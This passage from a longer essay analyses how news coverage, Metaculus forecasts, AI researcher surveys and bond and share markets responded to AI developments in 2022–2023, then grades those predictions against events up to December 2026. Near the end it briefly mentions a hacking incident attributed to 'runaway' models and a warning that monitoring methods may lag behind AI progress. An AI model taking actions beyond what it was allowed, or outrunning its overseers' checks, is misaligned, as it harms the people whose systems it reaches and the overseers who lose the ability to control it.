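Newspapers were not especially excited about AI in the year before ChatGPT. For *Disappointment or hype* (2026), Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen had coders classify 208 articles published in the *Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Of these, 46% focused mainly on benefits and 37% on drawbacks. Few articles made grand promises, and more criticized AI for falling short of earlier ones. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, even though the period included Sutskever's post, de Freitas's post and the first weeks of the Lemoine affair.

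Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mostly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with such a stake.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after. The study used 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites without paywalls, such as the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*. Software labelled the situation described in each sentence about AI, such as somebody warning somebody else. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, about sixfold, although the paper's abstract describes the increase as tenfold.

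The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Article length may explain part of that increase, because the later articles mentioned AI more often and so had more chances to include such a label. But danger also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all labels, which length cannot explain, and the share of labels for warnings roughly tripled. The researchers also read 400 of the danger-related sentences. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones.

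They also found that the share of AI articles mentioning AGI, a subject close to superintelligence, stayed at about 1.9%, while the number of such articles rose from 15 to 100. Someone who read only AI coverage would therefore have met the term no more often than before, but an ordinary news reader would have met it nearly seven times as often.

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, tried to measure how much headlines present AI as an alien force beyond human control. They coded 1,682 headlines from five national and five regional newspapers in the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany, over almost the same twelve months, for nine features, such as whether AI was the subject of the sentence, whether its verb usually describes a human action, and whether the headline mentioned a danger. They combined these features statistically into an "AI anxiety" index.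 The index rose 10.6% overall after ChatGPT's release, but fell 6.8% in the national papers and rose 61.4% in the regional ones.

The regional figure of 61% is probably misleading. The study gives separate increases for four of the five regional papers, and all are smaller. The regional average can rise faster than the individual papers' averages if each paper's share of the headlines changes. The study's growth figures imply that *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the lowest anxiety of all ten papers, supplied about three-quarters of the regional headlines before ChatGPT and about a third afterwards. The index is also a loose measure of anxiety, since it counts a headline as more anxious if it is easy to read or names few people and places.

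### Less hype than critics assumed?

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. Journalists were more critical than people had assumed, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. The papers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and tended to treat its arrival as unavoidable but its effects as uncertain. Magalhães still objected to the coverage, because presenting AI as inevitable suits the companies that sell it. Readers who are told that AI is inevitable may also expect it sooner, although the word implies no date.

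Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute in Oxford, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He cited a 2018 British study in which almost 60% of articles were about companies' products or announcements, and a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive coverage. In *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, Ranieri analysed 104 articles from the rival newspapers *Folha* and *O Globo* and judged them superficial and uncritical.

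Different methods explain much of this disagreement. Vicsek and colleagues counted only grand positive claims as hype, whereas Bareis includes frightening ones, so an article about extinction counts as hype for Bareis but as a harm in the other study. Most of the research Nielsen cited predated ChatGPT. The choice of newspapers also matters, because coverage became more alarming mainly on free, popular websites. The *New York Times*, Bareis's main example, had the third-highest score on the anxiety index, but its score fell after ChatGPT came out.

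The two studies that included *Folha* are harder to reconcile. An article can be shallow without exaggerating, and a newspaper can report conflicts between governments and companies without examining either side's claims. But whether coverage is "critical" depends partly on what the researcher hoped to find. Magalhães wanted more space for people who call for radical resistance to how companies develop and release AI, and few newspapers would have met that standard.

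### Whether coverage changed readers' opinions

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) came closest to finding out how readers reacted to the coverage, which studying articles alone cannot show. For *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, they surveyed the same Dutch adults repeatedly in 2023 and analysed 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that eleven Dutch news outlets published between January and October. They expected a moral panic, in which alarming coverage makes the public increasingly hostile to a new technology.

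The researchers first asked people how many days a week they read each outlet. Before each later survey, they multiplied that number by the number of articles about ChatGPT that the outlet had published in the previous four weeks, and added up the results. If a newspaper had published 20 such articles and a news site 10, someone who read the newspaper five days a week and the site every day would score 5 × 20 + 7 × 10 = 170. They used the logarithm of this total so that a few heavy readers would not dominate.

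To measure exposure to good or bad news, they also multiplied each outlet's part of the score by its average sentiment, which could range from −1 (every sentence about ChatGPT was negative) to 1 (every sentence was positive). If the newspaper averaged −0.2 and the site 0.1, the same reader would score 100 × (−0.2) + 70 × 0.1 = −13. Software translated the sentences into English and rated their sentiment, and its ratings agreed fairly well with a human coder's on a sample of 100.

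The table gives the average answers. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered the last two questions, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Survey in 2023 | Had heard of ChatGPT | Effect on society (7 = large) | Direction (1 = worse, 7 = better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March–April | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

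News helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. Among people who had not heard of it, the researchers' model predicted that 54% of those with high news exposure would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. The model controlled for age, education, social media use and attitudes to technology.

But Dubèl and colleagues found no sign that coverage changed what people thought of ChatGPT. They compared each person's answers with their earlier ones, and neither the amount of negative or positive news nor the strength of its language made a detectable difference. A large effect from negative news is unlikely, since a typical increase in exposure to it probably lowered opinion by no more than about 0.12 points on the seven-point scale.

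They also found no moral panic. Coverage of ChatGPT rose and then declined, and the share of negative sentences fell. This is compatible with the findings of Ryazanov and colleagues, who studied coverage of AI in general and compared it with the months before ChatGPT existed. For example, a story in which an expert warns about future AI can be neutral about ChatGPT.

The averages show one small shift towards alarm. Between the first two surveys in the table, people came to expect a larger and more harmful effect on society, though the rise in expected harm had reversed by the autumn. GPT-4 and the pause letter both appeared between those surveys or during the second. The shift may come partly from first-time respondents who had only just heard of ChatGPT, much as latecomers made the conversation on Twitter more critical.

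The study has several weaknesses. The researchers estimated exposure from people's general habits and did not know which articles anyone had read. They accounted for how much people used television and social media, but not for what they saw there about ChatGPT. More than a third of the people in the first survey in the table had dropped out by the last. Most importantly, the method compares people who saw more of a certain kind of coverage with people who saw less. If a story like Roose's reached almost everyone, through friends and television as well as newspapers, it could have changed everyone's opinion without producing a difference between the two groups.

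Dubèl and colleagues asked how much ChatGPT would affect society, but not when AGI or superintelligence would arrive, and none of the other studies of coverage surveyed readers. Their result also differs from that of Hoes and Gilardi, who found in experiments that reading headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Those participants had just read the headlines, while the Dutch respondents answered up to a month after an article appeared and might never have seen it. Both results would make sense if alarming news worries people briefly but rarely changes their settled opinion of a technology.

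## How far forecasts and financial markets moved, and why

Three groups provide more useful evidence of when people expected AGI than the general public does. Forecasters on Metaculus gave dates throughout 2022 and 2023, AI researchers gave theirs in large surveys in both years, and investors may have revealed their expectations through the prices they paid for bonds and shares.

### What the Metaculus questions ask

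Metaculus has two popular questions about AGI, and both require less than the term suggests. The weaker one is about when a single AI system will be able to pass a fairly easy Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to at least 90% of the time, score in the top quarter of students on the math section of an American college admissions test, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of an old Atari game within 100 hours of play.

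ARK Invest charted the stronger question, which requires a two-hour Turing test, expert knowledge of many subjects and the ability to assemble a model car from instructions. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, one system must have all these abilities and be able to explain what it does.

An AI could meet either set of conditions and still be unable to do most office jobs. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, objects in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the stronger definition is too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, and too loose because it doesn't require the ability to work independently for long periods or to have new scientific ideas. The names confused people at the time. When Leong (2023) posted the latest forecast dates on a forum in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years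 and AGI in 10*, one reader asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Another replied that the forecast was about the listed tests.

Neither question is about superintelligence, but according to Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, forecasters on another Metaculus question expected only one to five years between an AI that passed these tests and one that could beat people at everything.

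The people who answer such questions are unusually interested in AI, and their record on it was mixed. Vasco Grilo, a reader of Leong's post, compared past forecasts using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On 21 AI questions, the forecasters' combined prediction six months before the outcome scored 0.240, hardly better than always answering 50%. A combined prediction that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.119. The dates below are therefore better evidence of what a group interested in AI believed than of when AGI would come.

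### Most of the fall came before ChatGPT

| Date of forecast | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| About April 2022 | 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – |
| 1 July 2022 (top forecasters) | June 2030 | – |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 |
| Soon afterwards | January 2026 | October 2031 |

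On the weaker question, forecasters brought the date forward by about 14 years between April and October 2022, and by only two or three more in the next five months. On the stronger question, they brought it forward by about 17 years and then by another seven to nine. So roughly 85% of the total change on the weaker question, and 70% on the stronger one, came before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alexander looked at the whole curve for the weaker question and likewise saw a steep drop around April 2022 and little effect from ChatGPT or GPT-4.

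However, counting the change in years understates the later revision. In April 2022, forecasters expected to wait about 35 years for the stronger system. By October the expected wait was about 17 years, and by the following March it was about ten. It fell by about half in the first period, then by about two-fifths of what remained in the second. A person planning a career might have found the second revision at least as important as the first.

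A third Metaculus question was whether human-level AI would exist before 2040. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that the forecast probability also rose steeply twice, first from January to June 2022 and again after ChatGPT's release. By autumn 2023 it was above 95%.

### Why forecasters moved in 2022

*6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) recorded the first fall, a drop of six years, on 12 April. DeepMind's Gato paper and de Freitas's "The Game is Over" came a month later, so neither could have caused it. Sutskever's post about consciousness was already two months old, so it is unlikely to have caused such a sudden change.

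Most forecasters who explained themselves pointed to PaLM, a large language model that Google had described in a paper that month. PaLM involved no great theoretical advance over GPT-3, but Google had trained it with more computing power and it performed better, as earlier research had predicted. One forecaster said that Google could now turn money into smarter AI almost automatically. Another said that the result had been predictable but still removed uncertainty. That is a sound reason to revise a forecast, because someone who thinks a trend has a 60% chance of continuing should become more confident when it does, even if the result is no surprise.

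After DeepMind released Gato in May, one forecaster moved their prediction on the Metaculus question from 2034 to 2026. They had doubted that anybody would bother to build a single system that could both hold a conversation and play Atari games, and Gato could do both. This was good evidence about the Metaculus question but much weaker evidence about AGI, because the doubt had been about the question's odd mixture of tests.

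Metaculus also asked its users to predict what date its top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. When the question closed on 26 April, the median guess was May 2035, and the top forecasters gave June 2030. Some of the guesses may have been old, but the gap suggests that forecasters had not expected their views to shift so much further that spring.

New forecasters may explain part of the April drop. Readers of Leong's post noticed that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. If each forecaster had named one date, and all 70 newcomers had chosen dates earlier than the old median, the median would have moved from the date by which 50% of the original forecasters expected the system to the date by which 38% did, even if none of them had changed their minds. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the real effect could have been larger. One reader suspected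 that excitement about the new papers and panic on a related forum had drawn the newcomers in.

Alexander quotes a subtler explanation from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently joined OpenAI. Kokotajlo thought that striking events often lead people to reconsider a question they have neglected, and that they then change their forecasts because of arguments they could have considered earlier. The event may then explain little more than the timing of the change. Kokotajlo's own timeline had become shorter mostly because he sat down and built models.

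In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated when computers powerful enough to train a human-level AI would become affordable, and got a median of 2052. In 2022 Cotra moved the median 12 years earlier, to 2040, and gave four reasons. By Alexander's count, only about one and a half of the four amounted to GPT models being more impressive than expected. One was a lower standard for what counted as transformative AI, and the rest were corrections to the forecasting model's other assumptions.

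### What could have caused the second fall

Leong posted the March 2023 forecasts on 24 March, ten days after GPT-4's release. The pause letter cannot explain them because it became public several days later, despite the earlier date printed on it.

The same argument rules out the Goldman Sachs report, Hinton's departure from Google, the extinction statement and everything else later in the chronology. ChatGPT, the Bing chatbot, Roose's column, Altman's essay on AGI, GPT-4 and the "Sparks" paper all appeared in the almost five months between the October and March readings, so any of them could have contributed. New forecasters and further reflection could have contributed too. GPT-4 and ChatGPT are the most plausible causes because they gave forecasters direct evidence on several of the tests in the questions, including the mathematics exam. "Sparks" had been out for only two days by the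 March reading, though it may have affected a few people quickly.

The months after March give better evidence of how the warnings and company statements affected forecasts. The stronger forecast stood at October 2031 shortly after GPT-4 came out, and at about the start of 2032 on 3 January 2024, when ARK Invest took the figure for its chart. Ten of the nineteen events in the chronology happened between those dates, including the pause letter, the extinction statement, both of OpenAI's texts on superintelligence and the Q* leak. Some may have moved the forecast briefly, or two may have cancelled each other out, but together they produced no lasting shift to an earlier date. People who follow AI closely enough to forecast it had probably heard most of the arguments before. The warnings could still have changed the minds of people who had not.

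Metaculus forecasters have kept revising their forecasts. Their median for the stronger question was 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, and in early December Metaculus showed 15 April 2030.

### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* drew 738 responses from about 4,271 people contacted, between 12 June and 3 August 2022. The group repeated the survey from 5 to 24 October 2023 with six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 researchers took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) found that respondents from the new venues held similar views to the others, so the wider sample does not explain the change between the surveys.

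Both surveys asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do any task without human help, better and more cheaply than people. Both Metaculus questions set a much lower standard. Each survey respondent gave three dates, each with a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

| Survey | 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
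|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, in little more than one year. In the previous six years it had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. AI Impacts originally published the 2022 figure as 2059, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explained in their preprint that small changes in code and data cleaning had shifted it.

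The wording of the question affected forecasts more than the events of 2023 did. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks, yet respondents expected machines to reach the occupation milestone 69 years after the task milestone. The researchers also asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by a given year. The first group's answers implied that high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away, while the second group's implied 34 years.

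These gaps are a good reason not to take 2047 literally, but they cast much less doubt on the 13-year change, because the researchers used the same wordings in both surveys. Even the longer of the two waits in 2023 was shorter than the combined 37-year wait in 2022. Answers to the occupation question also fell by 48 years.

Researchers and Metaculus forecasters evidently changed their forecasts at different times. When the 2022 survey began, PaLM and Gato were already public and Metaculus users had brought their dates forward by years, but the researchers' estimate was almost the same as in 2016. The researchers' estimate changed over the following 14 months, during which 15 of the 19 events in the chronology took place, so the survey cannot be used to separate those events' effects.

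ChatGPT gave the researchers an obvious reason to reconsider their forecasts. Alexander asked judges which of the survey's milestones AI had reached, and they credited ChatGPT with five new ones. The 2022 respondents had expected these to take four to ten years, but ChatGPT came out less than four months after the survey closed. Respondents who used it did not need an open letter to see that their forecasts had been badly wrong.

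For the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks it moved later. If researchers had based their date for high-level machine intelligence on what AI could do at each task, the two would probably have moved more closely together. The 13-year fall looks more like a change in their general impression of the field, which either the models or the talk about them could have caused.

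The surveys also asked about superintelligence more directly than Metaculus did. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at all professions after high-level machine intelligence arrived. The median answer was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty, in both 2022 and 2023. So the researchers expected human-level AI sooner than before, but they did not expect superintelligence to follow it any faster, and most did not think superintelligence was imminent.

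### The superforecasters' one per cent

From mid-2022 until 31 October that year, 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. About 30 of them answered a question about AGI, and they gave a 1% chance that it would exist by 2030. Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the exact question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI existed. The five AI specialists who answered gave 9%, but five people are too few to represent their field.

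The tournament also included a question similar to the two on Metaculus, with conditions harder to meet than those of the weaker question but easier than those of the stronger one. The superforecasters' median date was 2060. On the same day, Metaculus forecasters gave 2028 for the weaker question and 2040 for the stronger one. Two groups of practised forecasters with access to the same public evidence thus disagreed by at least twenty years, which is more than the Metaculus forecasts moved after ChatGPT.

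The tournament forecasters gave inconsistent answers about when AGI would arrive, even though having to write down their reasons and try to persuade each other should have made them think carefully. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, while about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072, a difference that the two extra years can hardly explain.

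The later survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so many people must have answered after ChatGPT's release. The superforecasters' median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%. This suggests that ChatGPT had not convinced most of them that AGI was near, although nobody had asked them the same question beforehand. Samotsvety, another forecasting group with an outstanding record, followed AI more closely. In January 2023 it gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, using a definition based on a demanding Turing test. According to 80,000 Hours, this was considerably earlier than the group's 2022 forecasts. People with similar forecasting skill seem to have reacted very differently to the same developments, depending partly on how much they already knew and cared about AI.

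### Bond yields around model releases

Investors lose money when they are wrong, whereas forecasters on Metaculus lose only points. The economists Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of AGI in the US government bond market, most recently in a July 2026 version of their paper. They chose government bonds because these pay the same whichever AI company wins. If AI news changes bond prices, investors may have changed their expectations for the whole economy.

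A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding the bond until it pays out. At a 4% yield, a promise of $100 in 30 years costs $30.83. If the yield falls by ten basis points, or a tenth of a percentage point, the price rises about 3%, to $31.73. Investors have less reason to save for the future if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. In a simple economic model, they should therefore want fewer bonds, and yields should rise.

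Andrews and Farboodi listed 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Only seven fall in 2022 and 2023, starting with the release of ChatGPT. They measured how yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after, then did the same with 15 days on each side. Many of these periods overlap, so they used a regression that adds together the effects of all the releases close to a given day.

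Bond yields fell on average, by more than ten basis points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Much of the decline came in the two or three weeks before a model's release. News may have leaked, since outsiders had early access to some of the models, but the early start also makes other causes more plausible.

To check whether chance could explain the result, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number in each year the same, and calculated the change in yields around each set. They calculated the p-value by doubling the share of sets that produced a fall at least as large as the real one, which allows for unusually large rises too. For example, 100 such sets would give a p-value of about 0.04. In a second check, which left out releases after 7 July 2025, they kept the release dates but shifted the yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading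 days.

The economists also divided the releases by how the Metaculus forecast moved. The median date for the stronger question moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13 others. The table gives p-values corrected for testing many different bonds, which makes a chance result more likely.

| Releases | Days on each side | p-value, random dates | p-value, shifted yields |
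|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier Metaculus dates | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 with earlier Metaculus dates | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later Metaculus dates | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 with later Metaculus dates | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

Economists conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. The result for all 30 releases meets that threshold only with the shorter period and random dates. Andrews and Farboodi note that doubling the smaller p-value gives one figure for both periods, which is 0.078 for all the releases and 0.014 for the 17. The evidence that yields fell when Metaculus forecasters became more optimistic about progress is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that they fell after releases in general is weak.

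### What falling yields might mean

Yields fell, whereas expectations of explosive growth or extinction should raise them. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, an average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, either catastrophe or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in that annual chance adds up to almost three percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi consider these effects surprisingly large and discuss other explanations.

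Bond yields could fall even if investors expected AI to speed up growth. One possible explanation is that AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, while those who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more. Another is that the gains may go to rich households, which save much of what they receive and put some of it into bonds. A third is that growth from AI would make it easier for the American government to repay its debts, so its bonds become safer. If so, the price of insurance against a government default should also have fallen, but the economists found no clear pattern in it.

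None of these explains why yields did not rise when Metaculus dates moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that even the disappointing releases contained some good news. Around those 13 releases, the Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) poses a harder problem for the idea that bond investors were reacting to the approach of AGI. It extends an earlier version of the study to 47 models, including 23 with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about ten basis points around the release of closed models, rose by about as much around open ones, and hardly changed across the two groups combined. Metaculus dates shifted similarly around both kinds of release.

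If investors had only been revising their timelines, open and closed models should have had similar effects. Investors may also care about who will profit from AI, since open models spread the gains more widely, or the release dates may coincide with unrelated news. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases after which Metaculus dates moved earlier and those after which they moved later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. The two studies cover different models and periods, so neither refutes the other. The bond market probably reacted to something around closed releases, but it is unclear whether that had anything to do with AGI.

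The study is even less conclusive about 2022 and 2023. Using seven dates from those years, Andrews and Farboodi found changes in the same direction as in the full sample, but their estimates were much less precise. One of the dates is GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which sent investors into government bonds. The overall result holds without that date, but GPT-4's effect on yields can't be separated from the effect of the bank's collapse.

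The economists also tested the effects of releases, not of posts, letters or reports, and their method cannot fully separate them. The "Sparks" paper, the Goldman Sachs report and the pause letter all came out in the 15 trading days after GPT-4's release. In the 15 trading days after Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February, Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, Roose had his conversation with it and Altman published his essay on AGI.

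### Share prices

An advertisement for Bard, Google's chatbot, showed it wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. On 8 February 2023, after the press reported the mistake, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 8%, reducing its value by about $100 billion. Google had also held a disappointing presentation in Paris that day.

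Investors were probably worried that Microsoft would take some of Google's profitable search business, since a single factual error by one chatbot was little evidence of how soon AGI would arrive. The fall in Alphabet's share price is good evidence that investors took chatbots seriously as products, and that a demonstration could change a company's market value by a large amount within hours.

In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang used employees' jobs to estimate how much of each American company's work generative AI could do or assist with. After ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed companies earned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the least exposed. At that rate, the gap would reach roughly 4% in ten trading days. Investors apparently expected the most exposed companies to save on labour or get more from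 their staff, though the results varied widely within and between industries.

This comparison is better evidence than Alphabet's fall because it removes the effect of news that affected all companies equally. It also shows that investors reacted to ChatGPT months before the banks and consultancies published their estimates of its economic value. Their reaction does not necessarily mean they expected AGI soon, since a company can profit from automating its paperwork even if AGI is fifty years away. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement around model releases in the American share index they examined, or even in the shares of Nvidia, whose chips most of the leading laboratories use.

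## The predictions of 2022–2023 checked against events to December 2026

Most of the predictions made in 2022 and 2023 have not reached their deadlines, but the evidence available in late 2026 is good enough to grade many provisionally. The table includes two predictions from a sceptic, a forum user called titotal, who replied on 26 March 2023 to Leong's post about the Metaculus dates moving earlier. Titotal forecast an AI bubble like the dot-com boom and no AGI within ten years.

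A claim is "on course" if it will probably come true on current evidence, and "too vague" if no outcome could show it was wrong.

| Claim | Due | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, October 2022: 1% chance of AGI by 2030 | 2030 | Not yet due, but looks too low |
| Altman, December 2022: "we could get to real AGI in the next decade" | December 2032 | Too vague |
| Metaculus, March 2023: one system passes the weaker set of AGI tests | About mid-2025 | Missed |
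| Metaculus, March 2023: one system passes the stronger set | About 2033 | On course |
| Bubeck, March 2023: models will need a different system when answering, to plan and correct mistakes | None | Met in 2024 |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023: AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million jobs to automation | None | Too vague |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023: AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years | Ten years after wide adoption | Not yet due |
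| titotal, March 2023: an AI bubble grows within a couple of years, then dies down or bursts | None for the bust | Boom met, no bust so far |
| titotal, March 2023: no AGI within ten years | March 2033 | Not yet due, and depends on the definition |
| OpenAI, May 2023: "conceivable" that AI exceeds experts in most fields within ten years | May 2033 | Too vague |
| OpenAI, July 2023: superintelligence "could arrive this decade" | End of the decade | Too vague |
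| OpenAI, July 2023: solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence in four years | July 2027 | Not yet due, but likely to be missed |

Three of these claims are untestable because they are hedged with "could" or "conceivable". If Altman and his colleagues had made them as firm forecasts, the one about AI beating experts in most fields by 2033 would now be on course, as would the one about AGI by 2032, on many definitions. It would still be uncertain whether superintelligence will arrive by the end of the decade.

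The date forecast for the weaker Metaculus question passed without any system publicly completing all four tests. This is poor evidence that AI progressed slowly, because someone has to choose to test a single system on both a college admissions exam and an old Atari game. The date was also a median, so forecasters thought a later date was as likely as an earlier one.

OpenAI has seven months left to meet its target for solving alignment. According to a footnote in the announcement, a solution has to include evidence and arguments that convince other machine-learning and safety researchers. OpenAI dissolved the team working on this in 2024, and researchers are nowhere near agreeing that anyone has solved the problem. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI might greatly speed up AI development as early as 2027, and that methods for understanding and monitoring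 models might not keep up. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times reported the warning in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026).

### What AI could do by late 2026

The clearest advance was in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI. In 2023 Bubeck had said that proving a theorem no human could prove would leave no room for doubt.

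These systems still fail at most of the hard problems people give them. In October, OpenAI posted solutions or partial progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them, a high rate for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

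In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) called the summer's announcements hype. They argued that experts had found the mathematical results less original than they looked, and that a much-publicised hacking incident was due to poor security. They also objected that talk of "runaway" models shifts blame from a company to its product. The objection about blame is valid whatever the models can do, but the complaint about originality is hard to apply to the autumn's proofs.

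The record for software is longer. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. It runs a model on more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

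The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated that time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found no very large jumps that year, even from much bigger training runs. In January 2026, when the best model could complete tasks of about five hours, Cotra forecast that time horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

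The measurements have since become less reliable because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. The 12-hour estimate had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warns against trusting any figure above 16 hours. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of somebody's job, because METR's tasks are self-contained, a computer can mark most of them, and the human times come from people new to the project. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

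METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was fast but increasingly hard to measure. The models were much weaker at work that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

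In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI similarly found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and a model can learn from millions of checked attempts. Epoch also gave six leading models some of its own staff's work, and Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

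The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the benchmarks badly mislead forecasters. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI agents. Benchmark scores implied that September's best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so that figure was presumably about 12 minutes. The gap fell to 33 times when Naam compared the same models on both measures.

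The agents look particularly weak by the 80% standard. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so they could handle tasks of two or three hours at 50% reliability. Naam discusses the objection that the company's researchers may also ask for impossible things. Still, an agent that fails more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours needs supervision, which would keep it outside the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

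### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

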